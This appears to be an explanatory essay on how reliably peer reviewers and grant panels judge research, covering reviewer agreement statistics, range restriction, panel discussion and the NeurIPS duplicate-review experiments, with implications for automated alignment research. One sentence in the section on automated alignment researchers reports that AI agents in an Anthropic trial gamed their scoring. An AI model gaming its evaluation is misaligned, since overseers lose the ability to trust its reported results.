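# How reliable peer review and grant panels are at judging research quality, and what this implies for automated alignment research

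## How is research judged, and what would make the judging reliable?

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before a funder pays for it or a journal or conference publishes it. The judges (reviewers, or referees) usually know the field and often remain anonymous to the people they judge. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of academic medical research funding that passes through peer review at more than 95 percent. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) alone spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about 80 percent of it through competitive grants.

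We can partly measure whether the verdicts deserve that weight. A funder can give the same proposal to several reviewers and compare their scores, or wait some years and compare the scores with what the research led to. Both checks matter as much for work by AI systems as for work by people.

### The path of a grant proposal

*Peer reviewers’ dilemmas*, a study of grant review in the medical humanities and social sciences, describes a process that usually has three stages. Two or more outside experts judge the proposal separately. Members of the funder's panel then review it, and finally the panel meets to discuss the proposals and choose which to put forward.

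These steps vary considerably between funders. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the US agency carries them out. At least three members of a review group read each application, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The group generally discusses only the better-scoring half. After the discussion, every voting member enters a score, including those not assigned to write a critique, and NIH averages these into a final score. Many applications also get a percentile, which ranks them against the others that the same group reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, NIH's neurology institute. Groups are now discussing a smaller share of applications because there are so many. NIH had more than 35,000 under review for its January 2027 round,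 and its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) cuts the share that most groups discuss to 30–35 percent.

The budget then determines how far down the list a funder can go, and the score or rank below which the money runs out is the funding line. Some NIH institutes used to publish a fixed line in advance, called a "payline". In *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding*, thirteen directors of NIH institutes and centers (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026) explain that NIH no longer allows this. They describe a process in which staff weigh the reviews together with NIH's mission, the balance of topics, career stage, geography and available funds, and the director of each institute decides. In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further and withhold the final score from everyone outside the review group, reporting only whether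 an application was in the top quarter, was in the second quarter or went undiscussed. One reason it gives is that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".

*Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) follows 37,073 applications to the European Research Council (ERC), the main European funder of basic research. Panel members first score a short version of each proposal, giving the project and the applicant separate scores on a 5-point scale. The panel then meets and grades each proposal A, B or C, and only the A proposals (32 percent) go on. Next, panel members score a longer version, outside specialists send in reports, and the panel interviews every remaining applicant for half an hour before giving a final A or B. A final A means that the panel recommends funding. The ERC does not fund every A proposal, so the panel also ranks them and the ERC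 funds them from the top down. Of the finalists, 63 percent got an A but only 44 percent got money, so roughly three in ten recommended proposals went unfunded. The ERC prescribes no method for this ranking, and panels may differ in how they settle disagreements.

### Papers, and the difference between a plan and a result

A journal editor receives a finished manuscript and either rejects it immediately or sends it to reviewers, commonly two or three, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor makes the decision and may overrule them. In computer science, where conferences carry much of the prestige that journals have in other fields, a program committee, instead of an editor, chooses among all the submissions to a conference.

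As Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, grant reviewers have to forecast what a project will produce, while reviewers of papers can read the completed work. The Swiss National Science Foundation, whose reviews they studied, asks its outside experts about the applicant's track record, the relevance and originality of the research, the suitability of the methods and the feasibility of the project. It asks about track record and feasibility because grant reviewers have to guess whether the applicant will deliver, which reviewers of a finished paper don't have to do. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub add that this uncertainty about the outcome leaves more room for subjective preference.

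Mistakes also have different consequences in journal and grant review. Journals usually let authors revise and resubmit, and a rejected paper can go to another journal. Grant review typically has one round with no chance to revise, and Müller and colleagues cite Wessely's argument that rejected proposals are often for studies nobody will ever do. This also makes grant review hard to check, since a project that never ran has no results to compare with its score.

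### Agreement is not accuracy

The *reliability* of a judging process is how far repeated, independent judgments of the same work agree. Its *validity* is how far those judgments track what they are meant to measure, such as the later value of the research. Hesselberg and colleagues use a thermometer to explain why reliability matters. One can still trust a thermometer if two readings of the same body temperature, taken moments apart, differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, whatever the reason. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would show healthy people as having a fever.

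Reviewers can fail in this second way. In December 2010 *Science* published a paper online by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues, who reported that a bacterium could use arsenic in place of phosphorus in its molecules, including DNA. This contradicted much of basic biochemistry. *USA Today* later obtained the three reviews through a freedom of information request, and the Sandwalk blog post *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) quotes from them. All three reviewers were delighted. One found the methods "straightforward", and another called reviewing the paper "a rare pleasure" and thought it nearly publishable as it stood. In 2012 two research groups failed to replicate the result. The microbe tolerated arsenic but did not build it into its DNA, and critics blamed contaminated samples, as Chemistry World reports. *Science* retracted the paper in July 2025. According to Scientific American's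 *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, the journal had earlier reserved retraction for fraud or misconduct, but now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions. Ten of the co-authors signed a letter in response.

People remember this case because it went wrong, so we can't use it to judge how often reviewers agree on a mistake. Disagreement is also not always a fault. Hesselberg and colleagues note that reviewers with different expertise catch different problems, and that very high agreement may mean the reviewers are too alike.

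### Random error, shared error and three kinds of noise

The arsenic reviewers erred in the same direction, and a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would not have helped. Averaging independent scores reduces *random error*, which differs from judge to judge, but not *shared error*, which many judges make in the same direction.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgments to shots at a target in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*. Shots clustered tightly away from the bull's-eye show bias, and shots scattered all around it show noise. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is hidden, the scatter is still visible, but nobody can tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place. Reviewers and funders are mostly in this position, because the true value of a proposal may not emerge for decades and experts may never agree on how to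 measure it. That is why researchers have found it much easier to study reliability (whether reviewers agree) than validity (whether they are right).

The two components add up in a simple way. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary that applies the book to radiation oncology, give the formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose reviewers are on average 1 point too generous to a proposal, and their scores scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 2. A single score then has an expected squared error of 5, of which 1 comes from the shared bias and 4 from the scatter. Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers divides the scatter's contribution by four, which reduces the total to 1 + 1 = 2. With a hundred reviewers it is 1.04, and adding more cannot bring it below 1.

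Wahid and colleagues stress that a psychological bias adds to statistical bias (shared error) if most judges have it, and to noise if judges differ in it. In the ERC data, Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub found that reviewers who shared both citizenship and country of work with an applicant scored the project 0.164 points higher in the first round than reviewers who shared neither. On a panel of mixed nationalities, this favoritism shows up as disagreement, and averaging the scores dilutes it. If all the panel's members came from the applicant's country, they would share the error, and their scores would look consistent despite it.

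Noise itself comes in several kinds, and Hesselberg and colleagues take a three-part scheme from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein:

- *Level noise* is the lasting tendency of some judges to score higher or lower than others, whatever the case in front of them.
- *Pattern noise* belongs to the pairing of judge and case. One reviewer is harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals, another on qualitative ones.
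- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might score the same application differently on another day.

(Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as a part of pattern noise, so that the squares of level and pattern noise add up to the total.)

Level noise is the easiest to remove. When each proposal has several reviewers and each reviewer scores several proposals, a statistician can estimate one term for the proposal and another for the reviewer's leniency, as Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub do, and then subtract the leniency. This doesn't reduce pattern noise, and stable reviewer habits accounted for very little of the disagreement at the four Norwegian funders studied by Hesselberg and colleagues. Distinguishing pattern noise from occasion noise also requires the same person to score the same proposal twice.

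### A simple model of scores

To put numbers on reliability, statisticians start from a model that Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, state in its simplest form:

score = quality + error

Each work has one true quality. Each reviewer's score equals that quality plus an error, which averages zero, has the same variance for every work and is independent of the other errors. All three kinds of noise go into the error term. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the works:

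ICC = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

An ICC of 1 means that reviewers of the same work always give the same score. At 0, the scores carry no information about which work is which. This is the single-reviewer ICC, the reliability of one score. If a funder averages the scores of J reviewers, the variance of the error falls to var(error)/J while the variance of quality stays the same. Putting that into the definition gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the mean-score ICC:

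mean-score ICC = J × ICC / (1 + (J − 1) × ICC)

If the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the error is 3, the single-reviewer ICC is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces the error variance to 1 and raises the ICC to 0.50. Nine reviewers raise it to 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the mean score and true quality, which in this model is the square root of the ICC.

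| Reviewers | Error variance of the mean | Mean-score ICC | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 27 | 1/9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Each higher ICC level in the table requires three times as many reviewers as the level before. The correlations are also a best case. Bartoš and Martinková note that low reliability limits the usefulness of even a completely valid measure, and that any lack of validity adds further errors.

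The ICC cannot detect those further errors. Suppose that half of the variance the model attributes to quality comes from reviewers' shared taste for fashionable topics, which is unrelated to merit. Reviewers of the same proposal all add the same bonus, so the ICC treats it as a real difference between proposals and stays at 0.25 for one reviewer and 0.75 for nine. But the correlation between the nine-reviewer mean and real quality falls from 0.87 to 0.61, and it stays below 0.71 however many reviewers are added.

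Every ICC also depends on which works are compared, because similar proposals vary little in quality. If the variance in quality falls from 1 to 0.25 in the case above, the single-reviewer ICC drops from 0.25 to about 0.08, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. Statisticians call this range restriction. The Spearman-Brown formula also requires reviewers' errors to be independent, and panel discussion makes them dependent. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that scores may converge after a discussion because members defer to authority or anchor on an early opinion, which raises agreement without adding information. An average over a whole NIH review group is therefore less informative than an average over the same number of separate readings.

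Some studies of peer review report other statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance when they sort works into categories, such as accept and reject. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each judge uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among any number of judges with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for categories, ranks or numerical scores, even when some judgments are missing.

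All of this also applies to automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose, run and report experiments meant to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the possibility that such agents will make ideas so easy to produce that evaluating them becomes the bottleneck. Somebody must inspect both the agents' results and their methods, since the agents in Anthropic's trial sometimes gamed the scoring.

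## How far do reviewers agree about the same work?

Two reviewers of the same proposal or manuscript usually give scores that correlate between 0.2 and 0.4. In the simple model of scores, this correlation equals the single-reviewer ICC. A few well-known studies report no agreement, and others report a great deal. These results differ mostly because the researchers compared different works and used different statistics.

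### Four Norwegian funders

In the newest large study, Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications. About 6,000 reviewers wrote them between 2013 and 2024 for the Research Council of Norway and three smaller funders of medical and health research. The reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The main analysis covers 89,284 of the reviews, mostly because reviews could be compared only when an application had at least two of the same type (for example, from outside experts or from panel members).

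They measured disagreement in two ways. The average deviation is how far a reviewer's score typically lies from the mean score of the same application. It came to 0.57 points, which sounds small on a seven-point scale. But most scores fell in a narrow band, with a standard deviation of 1.08. If somebody had shuffled all the scores and dealt them out to applications at random, the average deviation would still have been only about 0.7, by a rough calculation. The ICC takes this narrow spread into account and gives a less flattering picture:

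| Funder | Standard deviation of scores | Average deviation | Single-reviewer ICC | Mean-score ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Research Council of Norway | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The last column is for the average of the three to five reviews an application typically received. No funder reached the 0.75 threshold, and reaching it would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The Foundation Dam's reviewers were the closest together in points but had the lowest ICC because its applications all received similar scores (range restriction).

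Stable tendencies of individual reviewers, such as harshness or leniency, accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variance in disagreement. Another 24.1 percent came from differences between applications, since reviewers disagreed much more about some than others. The residual, 55.2 percent, was specific to one reviewer's reading of one application. Most of the rest came from the Kavli Trust, which had only twelve reviewers. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for its reviewer's usual leniency, disagreement fell by about 1.5 percent.

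In the Norwegian data, outside experts, whom funders pick for their knowledge of the topic, disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15 percent of the average deviation. The researchers had predicted the opposite. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also reports that scores differed slightly more between pairs of reviewers with more expertise. Experts may notice more of the questions on which informed people differ. Funders may also send them the most complex applications, and the Norwegian data can't separate these explanations. Reviewers with more responsibility for an application, who presumably spent more time on it, disagreed about 6 percent less.

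### Austria, and a puzzle about the humanities

Agreement was similar at the Austrian Science Fund, Austria's main funder of basic research. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analyzed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals from 1999 to 2009. The ICC was 0.26 for a single reviewer and 0.50 for the average of the 2.8 reviews that a proposal typically had.

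Reviewers in the humanities appear to be the most reliable by ICC, which ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. In Norway, however, humanities reviewers appear to be the least reliable, since their average deviation exceeded that of mathematics and the natural sciences by 13 percent of the overall mean.

The two findings are compatible, because the Norwegian comparison measures disagreement in points, while the Austrian one uses the ICC, which also depends on how much the proposals differ. Mutz and colleagues estimate that on the fund's scale from 0 to 100, the variance between proposals was 81 in the humanities and 36 in the natural sciences. Subtracting these from the total variances in the same model leaves about 157 for disagreement between reviewers in the humanities and 134 in the natural sciences. So reviewers of the Austrian humanities proposals also disagreed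 more with each other, but the proposals varied so much more that the ICC was still higher.

### Journals

Journal reviewers read finished work, which might seem easier to agree on than a plan. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 reliability estimates from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC was 0.34, a little above the figures from Norway and Austria.

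Even the figure of 0.34 may be too high. It comes from a model that allows the true level of agreement to vary between studies, which gives small studies relatively more weight. A model that assumes one true level, and so gives more weight to large studies, produces 0.23. Larger studies found less agreement, with an expected ICC of 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues take this as a sign of publication bias, in which small studies are published only if they find high agreement. They found no clear difference in agreement between disciplines, or between journals that hide authors' names from reviewers and journals that don't.

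Some of the studies reported Cohen's kappa instead, with a mean of 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend accepting 30 percent of manuscripts, they would agree on 58 percent of them by chance alone (0.3² + 0.7²). With a kappa of 0.17, they would agree on about 65 percent.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, reports that reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. It criticizes kappa, recommends other statistics, and questions the common view that journal review is unreliable.

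The same value of kappa can describe very different situations. If two reviewers each recommend accepting only 10 percent of manuscripts, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to agreement on 85 percent. Nearly all of this high agreement comes from papers that both reviewers reject. Of the papers that one reviewer would accept, the other would accept only about a quarter. For a selective journal, this overlap in acceptances matters more than overall agreement, and the low kappa reflects how small it is.

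### The study that found no agreement

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reported the most discouraging result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for an R01, NIH's standard research project grant. NIH had funded all 25, some at the first attempt and some after a revision. The reviewers followed the usual instructions, wrote critiques listing strengths and weaknesses, and gave 83 scores in total, about three per application.

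The estimated ICC was exactly 0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Reviewers agreed no more in their critiques than in their scores. Pier and colleagues also looked at how reviewers turned critiques into scores. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), an article from the researchers' university, reports that each reviewer did this consistently. But different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

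Some later writers cited this as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) object in *When zero may not be zero* that the study cannot show this, because it included only successful applications, from roughly the top 18 percent. This problem is called range restriction.

Suppose that across all applications the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of the error is 2. The single-reviewer ICC is then 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. If quality follows a bell curve, its variance among the true top 18 percent of applications is about 0.21, and the ICC for that group is 0.21/(0.21 + 2), or about 0.09. This is well inside the interval that Pier and colleagues reported.

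Erosheva and colleagues measured agreement without the restriction, using two sets of scores that cover the full range of application quality. One set contained the scores reviewers gave, before any discussion, to a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications to NIH from 2014 to 2016. The other covered 72 applications reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review as a service. The single-reviewer ICC was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at AIBS. For the average of three reviewers, it was 0.61 at NIH and 0.64 at AIBS.

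They then removed the worst applications step by step, recalculating the ICC each time. The estimate fell to zero in both sets after they had removed about 30 percent of the applications. When they instead started with only the worst applications and added better ones, the estimate stayed near zero until the group included more than 40 to 45 percent of the total.

These zeros also need careful interpretation, because Erosheva and colleagues sorted the applications by the same scores whose agreement they were measuring. In the example above, picking the top 18 percent by the average of three scores leaves a variance of about 0.35 between the averages, whereas reviewers' errors alone would normally produce 0.67. The usual method of estimation subtracts 0.67 from 0.35 and reports the negative result as zero, even though the chosen applications still differ in quality, with a variance of about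 0.53. Erosheva and colleagues have therefore shown how easily a zero can arise, which was their aim, but have not measured how well reviewers can tell good applications apart.

The same calculation also weakens their reply a little. NIH has to choose with noisy scores and can't identify the true top 18 percent, so weaker applications get through and the funded group is more varied than the example assumed. If NIH took the top 18 percent by the average of three reviewers' scores, a new set of reviewers reading the winners should have an ICC of about 0.21, which is above the upper end of Pier and colleagues' interval. NIH's real decisions also involve discussion, revision and staff judgment, so the right figure is uncertain. Range restriction probably explains most of the fall from 0.34, but perhaps not all of it.

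Erosheva and colleagues also point out that, with only three reviewers per application, an estimate can be exactly zero by chance when the true value is small but positive.

Pier and colleagues' result suggests that reviewers can hardly rank applications that are all good, though it doesn't show that they can't tell good applications from bad ones. Funders often need such a ranking. When a budget covers one application in five, agreement about the bottom half is of little use. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* describes this problem with a hypothetical cutoff of 2.0, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Pairs of reviewers agreed about which side of the cutoff an application belonged on for 81–82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33–35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Part of the reason is that the fundable band is narrow, from 1.0 to 1.9, so a small difference in scores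 can put two reviewers on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Erosheva and colleagues think reviewers might be better at telling the strongest applications apart if funders asked them to. NIH tells reviewers to rate each application on a scale meant for all possible submissions, and reviewers may focus on identifying the weak ones. Erosheva and colleagues reasonably suggest that using separate reviewers for the finalists, or comparing strong applications directly, could produce finer distinctions, but they did not test the idea.

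The restriction affects published papers as well. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014) examined a service in which biomedical scientists recommend papers that have already appeared in journals. The study covered almost 147,000 ratings of "good", "very good" or "exceptional", and again found low agreement. Every paper had passed peer review and been recommended by at least one scientist, and the service did not publish negative ratings. In such a group, one would expect low agreement even from fairly accurate judges.

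### Why does the Marie Curie program look so good?

The European Union's Marie Curie program, which funds fellowships and research training, seems to be the main exception to low agreement among reviewers. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three reviewers independently scored each proposal from 0 to 100, then met to agree on a final score. The median average deviation of the independent scores was 5.4 points, and the ICC was 0.67. Since the final score was nearly always close to the average of the three independent scores, the researchers suggested that the EU could skip the meeting for many proposals.

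Much of the apparent contrast with other funders arises because reviewers used only a small part of the scale. The final scores had a mean of about 80 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 11, so a deviation of 5.4 points is about half a standard deviation. Scores at the Foundation Dam were also bunched together, which kept the differences in points small.

The 0.67 is harder to interpret, because Pina and colleagues don't specify whether it describes one reviewer or the average of three. Their other results suggest it describes the average. Reviewers scored each proposal on four or five criteria, such as scientific quality and impact, and two reviewers' scores for the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. If each criterion has equal weight, the published correlations together imply that two reviewers' total scores correlate at about 0.39. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives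 a reliability of 0.66 for the average of three reviewers, very close to the published 0.67.

The comparable figures are therefore about 0.4 for a single Marie Curie reviewer, 0.34 at NIH and 0.18 to 0.29 in Norway. Marie Curie reviewers still agree somewhat more, and it isn't clear why. Pina and colleagues suggest that the high quality of the proposals contributed. That could explain the small differences between reviewers' scores, but uniformly strong proposals should lower the ICC. The proposals may have varied more in quality than those elsewhere, or the common criteria may have helped.

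Pina, Buljan and colleagues (2021) followed up with 75,624 proposals in *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*. They found a mean average deviation of 7.0 points between 2007 and 2018 and again described agreement as high, but their figures for proposals from 2014 onward make it look more ordinary. All three reviewers were within 10 points of each other for only 25 percent of these proposals, and every pair of reviewers was more than 10 points apart for 12 percent. Ten points is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the final fellowship scores, and only about 15 percent of fellowship applications succeeded, so a gap of that size can easily decide the result.

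### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think low agreement can be a good sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote Langfeldt, who argued that a panel whose members disagree may be highly competent, because it represents many views of what good research is. On this view, pairing a specialist with a generalist may raise validity even though it lowers reliability.

In an extreme case, reviewers can judge perfectly and still show no agreement. Suppose the value of a proposed clinical trial depends equally on its statistics and its medical importance, and the two are unrelated across proposals. A statistician scores only the statistics of every proposal, a physician scores only the importance, and neither makes any errors. Their scores have zero correlation, so the ICC is zero, but the average of the two scores puts the proposals in exactly the right order.

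The evidence is mixed on how much real disagreement is of this kind. The greater disagreement among experts in Norway fits the idea, but other findings fit it less well. For example, two NIH reviewers who list the same number of weaknesses but give different scores may just be using the scale differently, in which case the funder learns nothing about the proposal from the difference.

The Marie Curie scores are also hard to square with it. If reviewers mainly contributed different expertise, a statistician should mark down a weak method and leave the score for training alone. Instead, each reviewer's scores on different criteria rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.74. When Pina and colleagues looked for the main patterns behind the scores, they found one for each reviewer and none for the separate criteria. Reviewers seem to form an overall impression and then score every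 criterion to match. (This isn't conclusive, since a reviewer who spots a fatal flaw may have good reason to mark down everything.)

Even when reviewers' disagreement is useful, its effect on a proposal shouldn't be left to chance. In the example, every proposal went to one statistician and one physician. If some went to two statisticians and others to two physicians, their ranking would depend on which reviewers they happened to get, however good the reviews were. A funder that wants different kinds of expertise has to make sure that every proposal gets them.

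Averaging scores can also waste the benefit of having diverse reviewers. If one of four reviewers notices an error that ruins the design, and the other three miss it and are enthusiastic, the average score will still be fairly high. The dissenter's critique is more useful than their score, and somebody has to read it and decide whether the objection is right.

Whatever the cause of the disagreement, Hesselberg and colleagues propose asking whether another plausible set of reviewers would have reversed the decision. If so, they argue, the process is unreliable even if every review was thoughtful, because the result depends more on the choice of reviewers than on the content of the application. The most direct way to test this is to send the same applications to separate panels, though this is usually expensive and difficult to arrange.

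## Would a second panel choose the same work?

Only a few research teams have had separate panels judge the same work. In the best-known tests, the panels disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. At a conference that accepted fewer than one paper in four, this meant that one panel rejected half of the papers the other accepted.

### Judging 150 proposals again

The first large test used proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon took 50 proposals each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded exactly half of each group. They sent each proposal to close to four new reviewers and ranked the proposals by their new average scores. In 1981 they reported in *Science* that the new reviews "reversed" NSF's decision in 25 percent of cases, meaning that a funded proposal ranked in the bottom half or a declined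 one ranked in the top half.

If the new ranking had been unrelated to the old one, half of the proposals would have switched sides. The observed 25 percent is midway between that and perfect agreement. Cole and colleagues concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on which reviewers it happens to get.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that nobody at NSF had made the funding decisions a second time. NSF's program directors make those decisions, and they said they relied heavily on the reviewers' comments, not just the scores. In economics they also had the advice of a panel, which the study did not recreate. Directors also choose from all the proposals submitted, not from a sample selected so that half of them had been funded. We therefore don't know what they would have decided with the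 second set of reviews.

Harnad also pointed out that the count of reversals adds no information beyond the correlation between the old and new average scores, which was 0.60 to 0.66 depending on the field. If both sets of averages follow bell curves and correlate at 0.63, about 28 percent of proposals will be above the midpoint in one set and below it in the other. With four reviewers per proposal, the Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer, which is typical of the later studies. So "half luck" describes the usual disagreement between reviewers, after their scores are averaged and the ranking is cut at the middle, where many proposals have similar scores.

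Harnad also disliked the word "luck", since reviewers may disagree for good reasons. His criticism of the design is fair, but it doesn't show whether the true reversal rate was higher or lower than 25 percent. Program directors might have corrected for an odd set of reviews or added inconsistencies of their own.

### Discussion makes a panel agree with itself

NIH panels discuss applications as a group, which might reduce such differences. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested this with 42 reviewers in four panels, using the same pool of 25 applications as their 2018 study of individual scores. Each panel followed NIH's usual procedure, with three reviewers assigned to each application and a discussion of the better-scoring half.

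The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

| Scores | Within a panel (average) | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After talking, the members of each panel agreed far more with each other, but the panels did not agree on the applications.

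Discussion fairly clearly failed to bring the panels together in this study, but there is only weak evidence that it drove them apart. The first row covers all 25 applications and the other rows only those that the panels discussed, for which agreement between panels was already −0.01 before discussion. Pier and colleagues also found that the gap between panels' average scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points for the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed. However, a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well beforehand, which kept the early scores in this comparison close together while the final scores were free to spread out. Discussion also failed to make scores more reliable in a Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues cite, in which Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels and gave both the same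 65 applications.

The videotapes show how a panel converges. In one meeting, the three reviewers of an application the researchers call "Molloy" had each just announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. One reviewer moved to 5, and the other two immediately followed. In another panel, the application's reviewers had started from the same average, 3.0, and ended there. The researchers counted fifteen challenges of this kind across the four meetings. Panels with more challenges had more score changes, although four panels are too few to establish much.

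A small calculation shows why such convergence need not make a panel more accurate. Suppose that the single-reviewer ICC is 0.25 and each panel has three reviewers. The average scores of two separate panels then correlate at 0.50. Several things could happen when the reviewers talk:

- Everyone moves to the panel's average. Agreement inside the panel becomes perfect, but the average is the same as before, so the panels still correlate at 0.50.
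- Everyone adopts the opinion of the most confident member, who is no more accurate than the others. Agreement inside the panel is again perfect, but each panel now has only one independent opinion, and the correlation between panels falls to 0.25.
- Somebody points out a real flaw that the others had missed. A second panel has a fair chance of finding the same flaw, so the correlation between panels rises.

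When panelists who disagreed come to agree, they may have learned something about the application or just settled on a number. An observer in the room would see agreement either way, so finding out which happened requires a second panel to review the same application.

### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice repeated its whole review process, including the final decision, which avoids Harnad's main objection to the NSF study. The first time was in 2014, when program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two committees independently judge about 10 percent of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

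The program chairs of 2021 ran a larger version, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They picked 10 percent of the submissions at random and made a second copy of each. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs (who oversee the reviewers and recommend a decision), and divided them at random between the copies. The committees did not know that any paper had a twin. When the authors got their first reviews, 882 of the duplicated papers were still in the running, and these ended up as follows:

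| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 1 accepts** | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| **Committee 1 rejects** | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| **Total** | 195 | 687 | 882 |

(The 580 include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing their reviews.)

The committees split on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, which is 23.0 percent of the 882. Between them they made 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances, and in 203 of these, or 50.6 percent, the other committee rejected the paper. So both percentages count the same 203 papers. The second is much higher because it leaves out the 580 papers that neither committee accepted, which make up most of the agreement. In general:

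share of accepted papers that fail a rerun = split rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

The share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected is 0.230 / (2 × 0.227) = 0.506. The acceptance rate is doubled because the acceptances come from two committees, while each split paper is counted once. A submitted paper had a 23 percent chance of a different outcome with another committee, and 50.6 percent of the papers in the conference program would be missing after a rerun. A rejected paper had a 14.9 percent chance of getting in on a second try.

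If each committee had accepted 22.7 percent of papers at random, the two would have disagreed on 35.1 percent of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and each would have rejected 77.3 percent of the papers the other accepted. The real committees' rates were about 35 percent lower on both measures, which is equivalent to a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. They agreed on 99 acceptances, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.17 for individual journal reviewers, so whole committees agreed more than individual reviewers did, though they judged different work.

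NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and many researchers suspected that its reviewing had become more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign of this. The 2014 committees beat the coin by 31 percent, which is close given the small number of papers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves out the 118 withdrawn papers, on which the committees could not disagree, and gets a split rate of 26.6 percent for 2021. The improvement over the coin is then 31 percent as well. (The 50.6 percent doesn't change, since nobody had accepted the withdrawn papers.)

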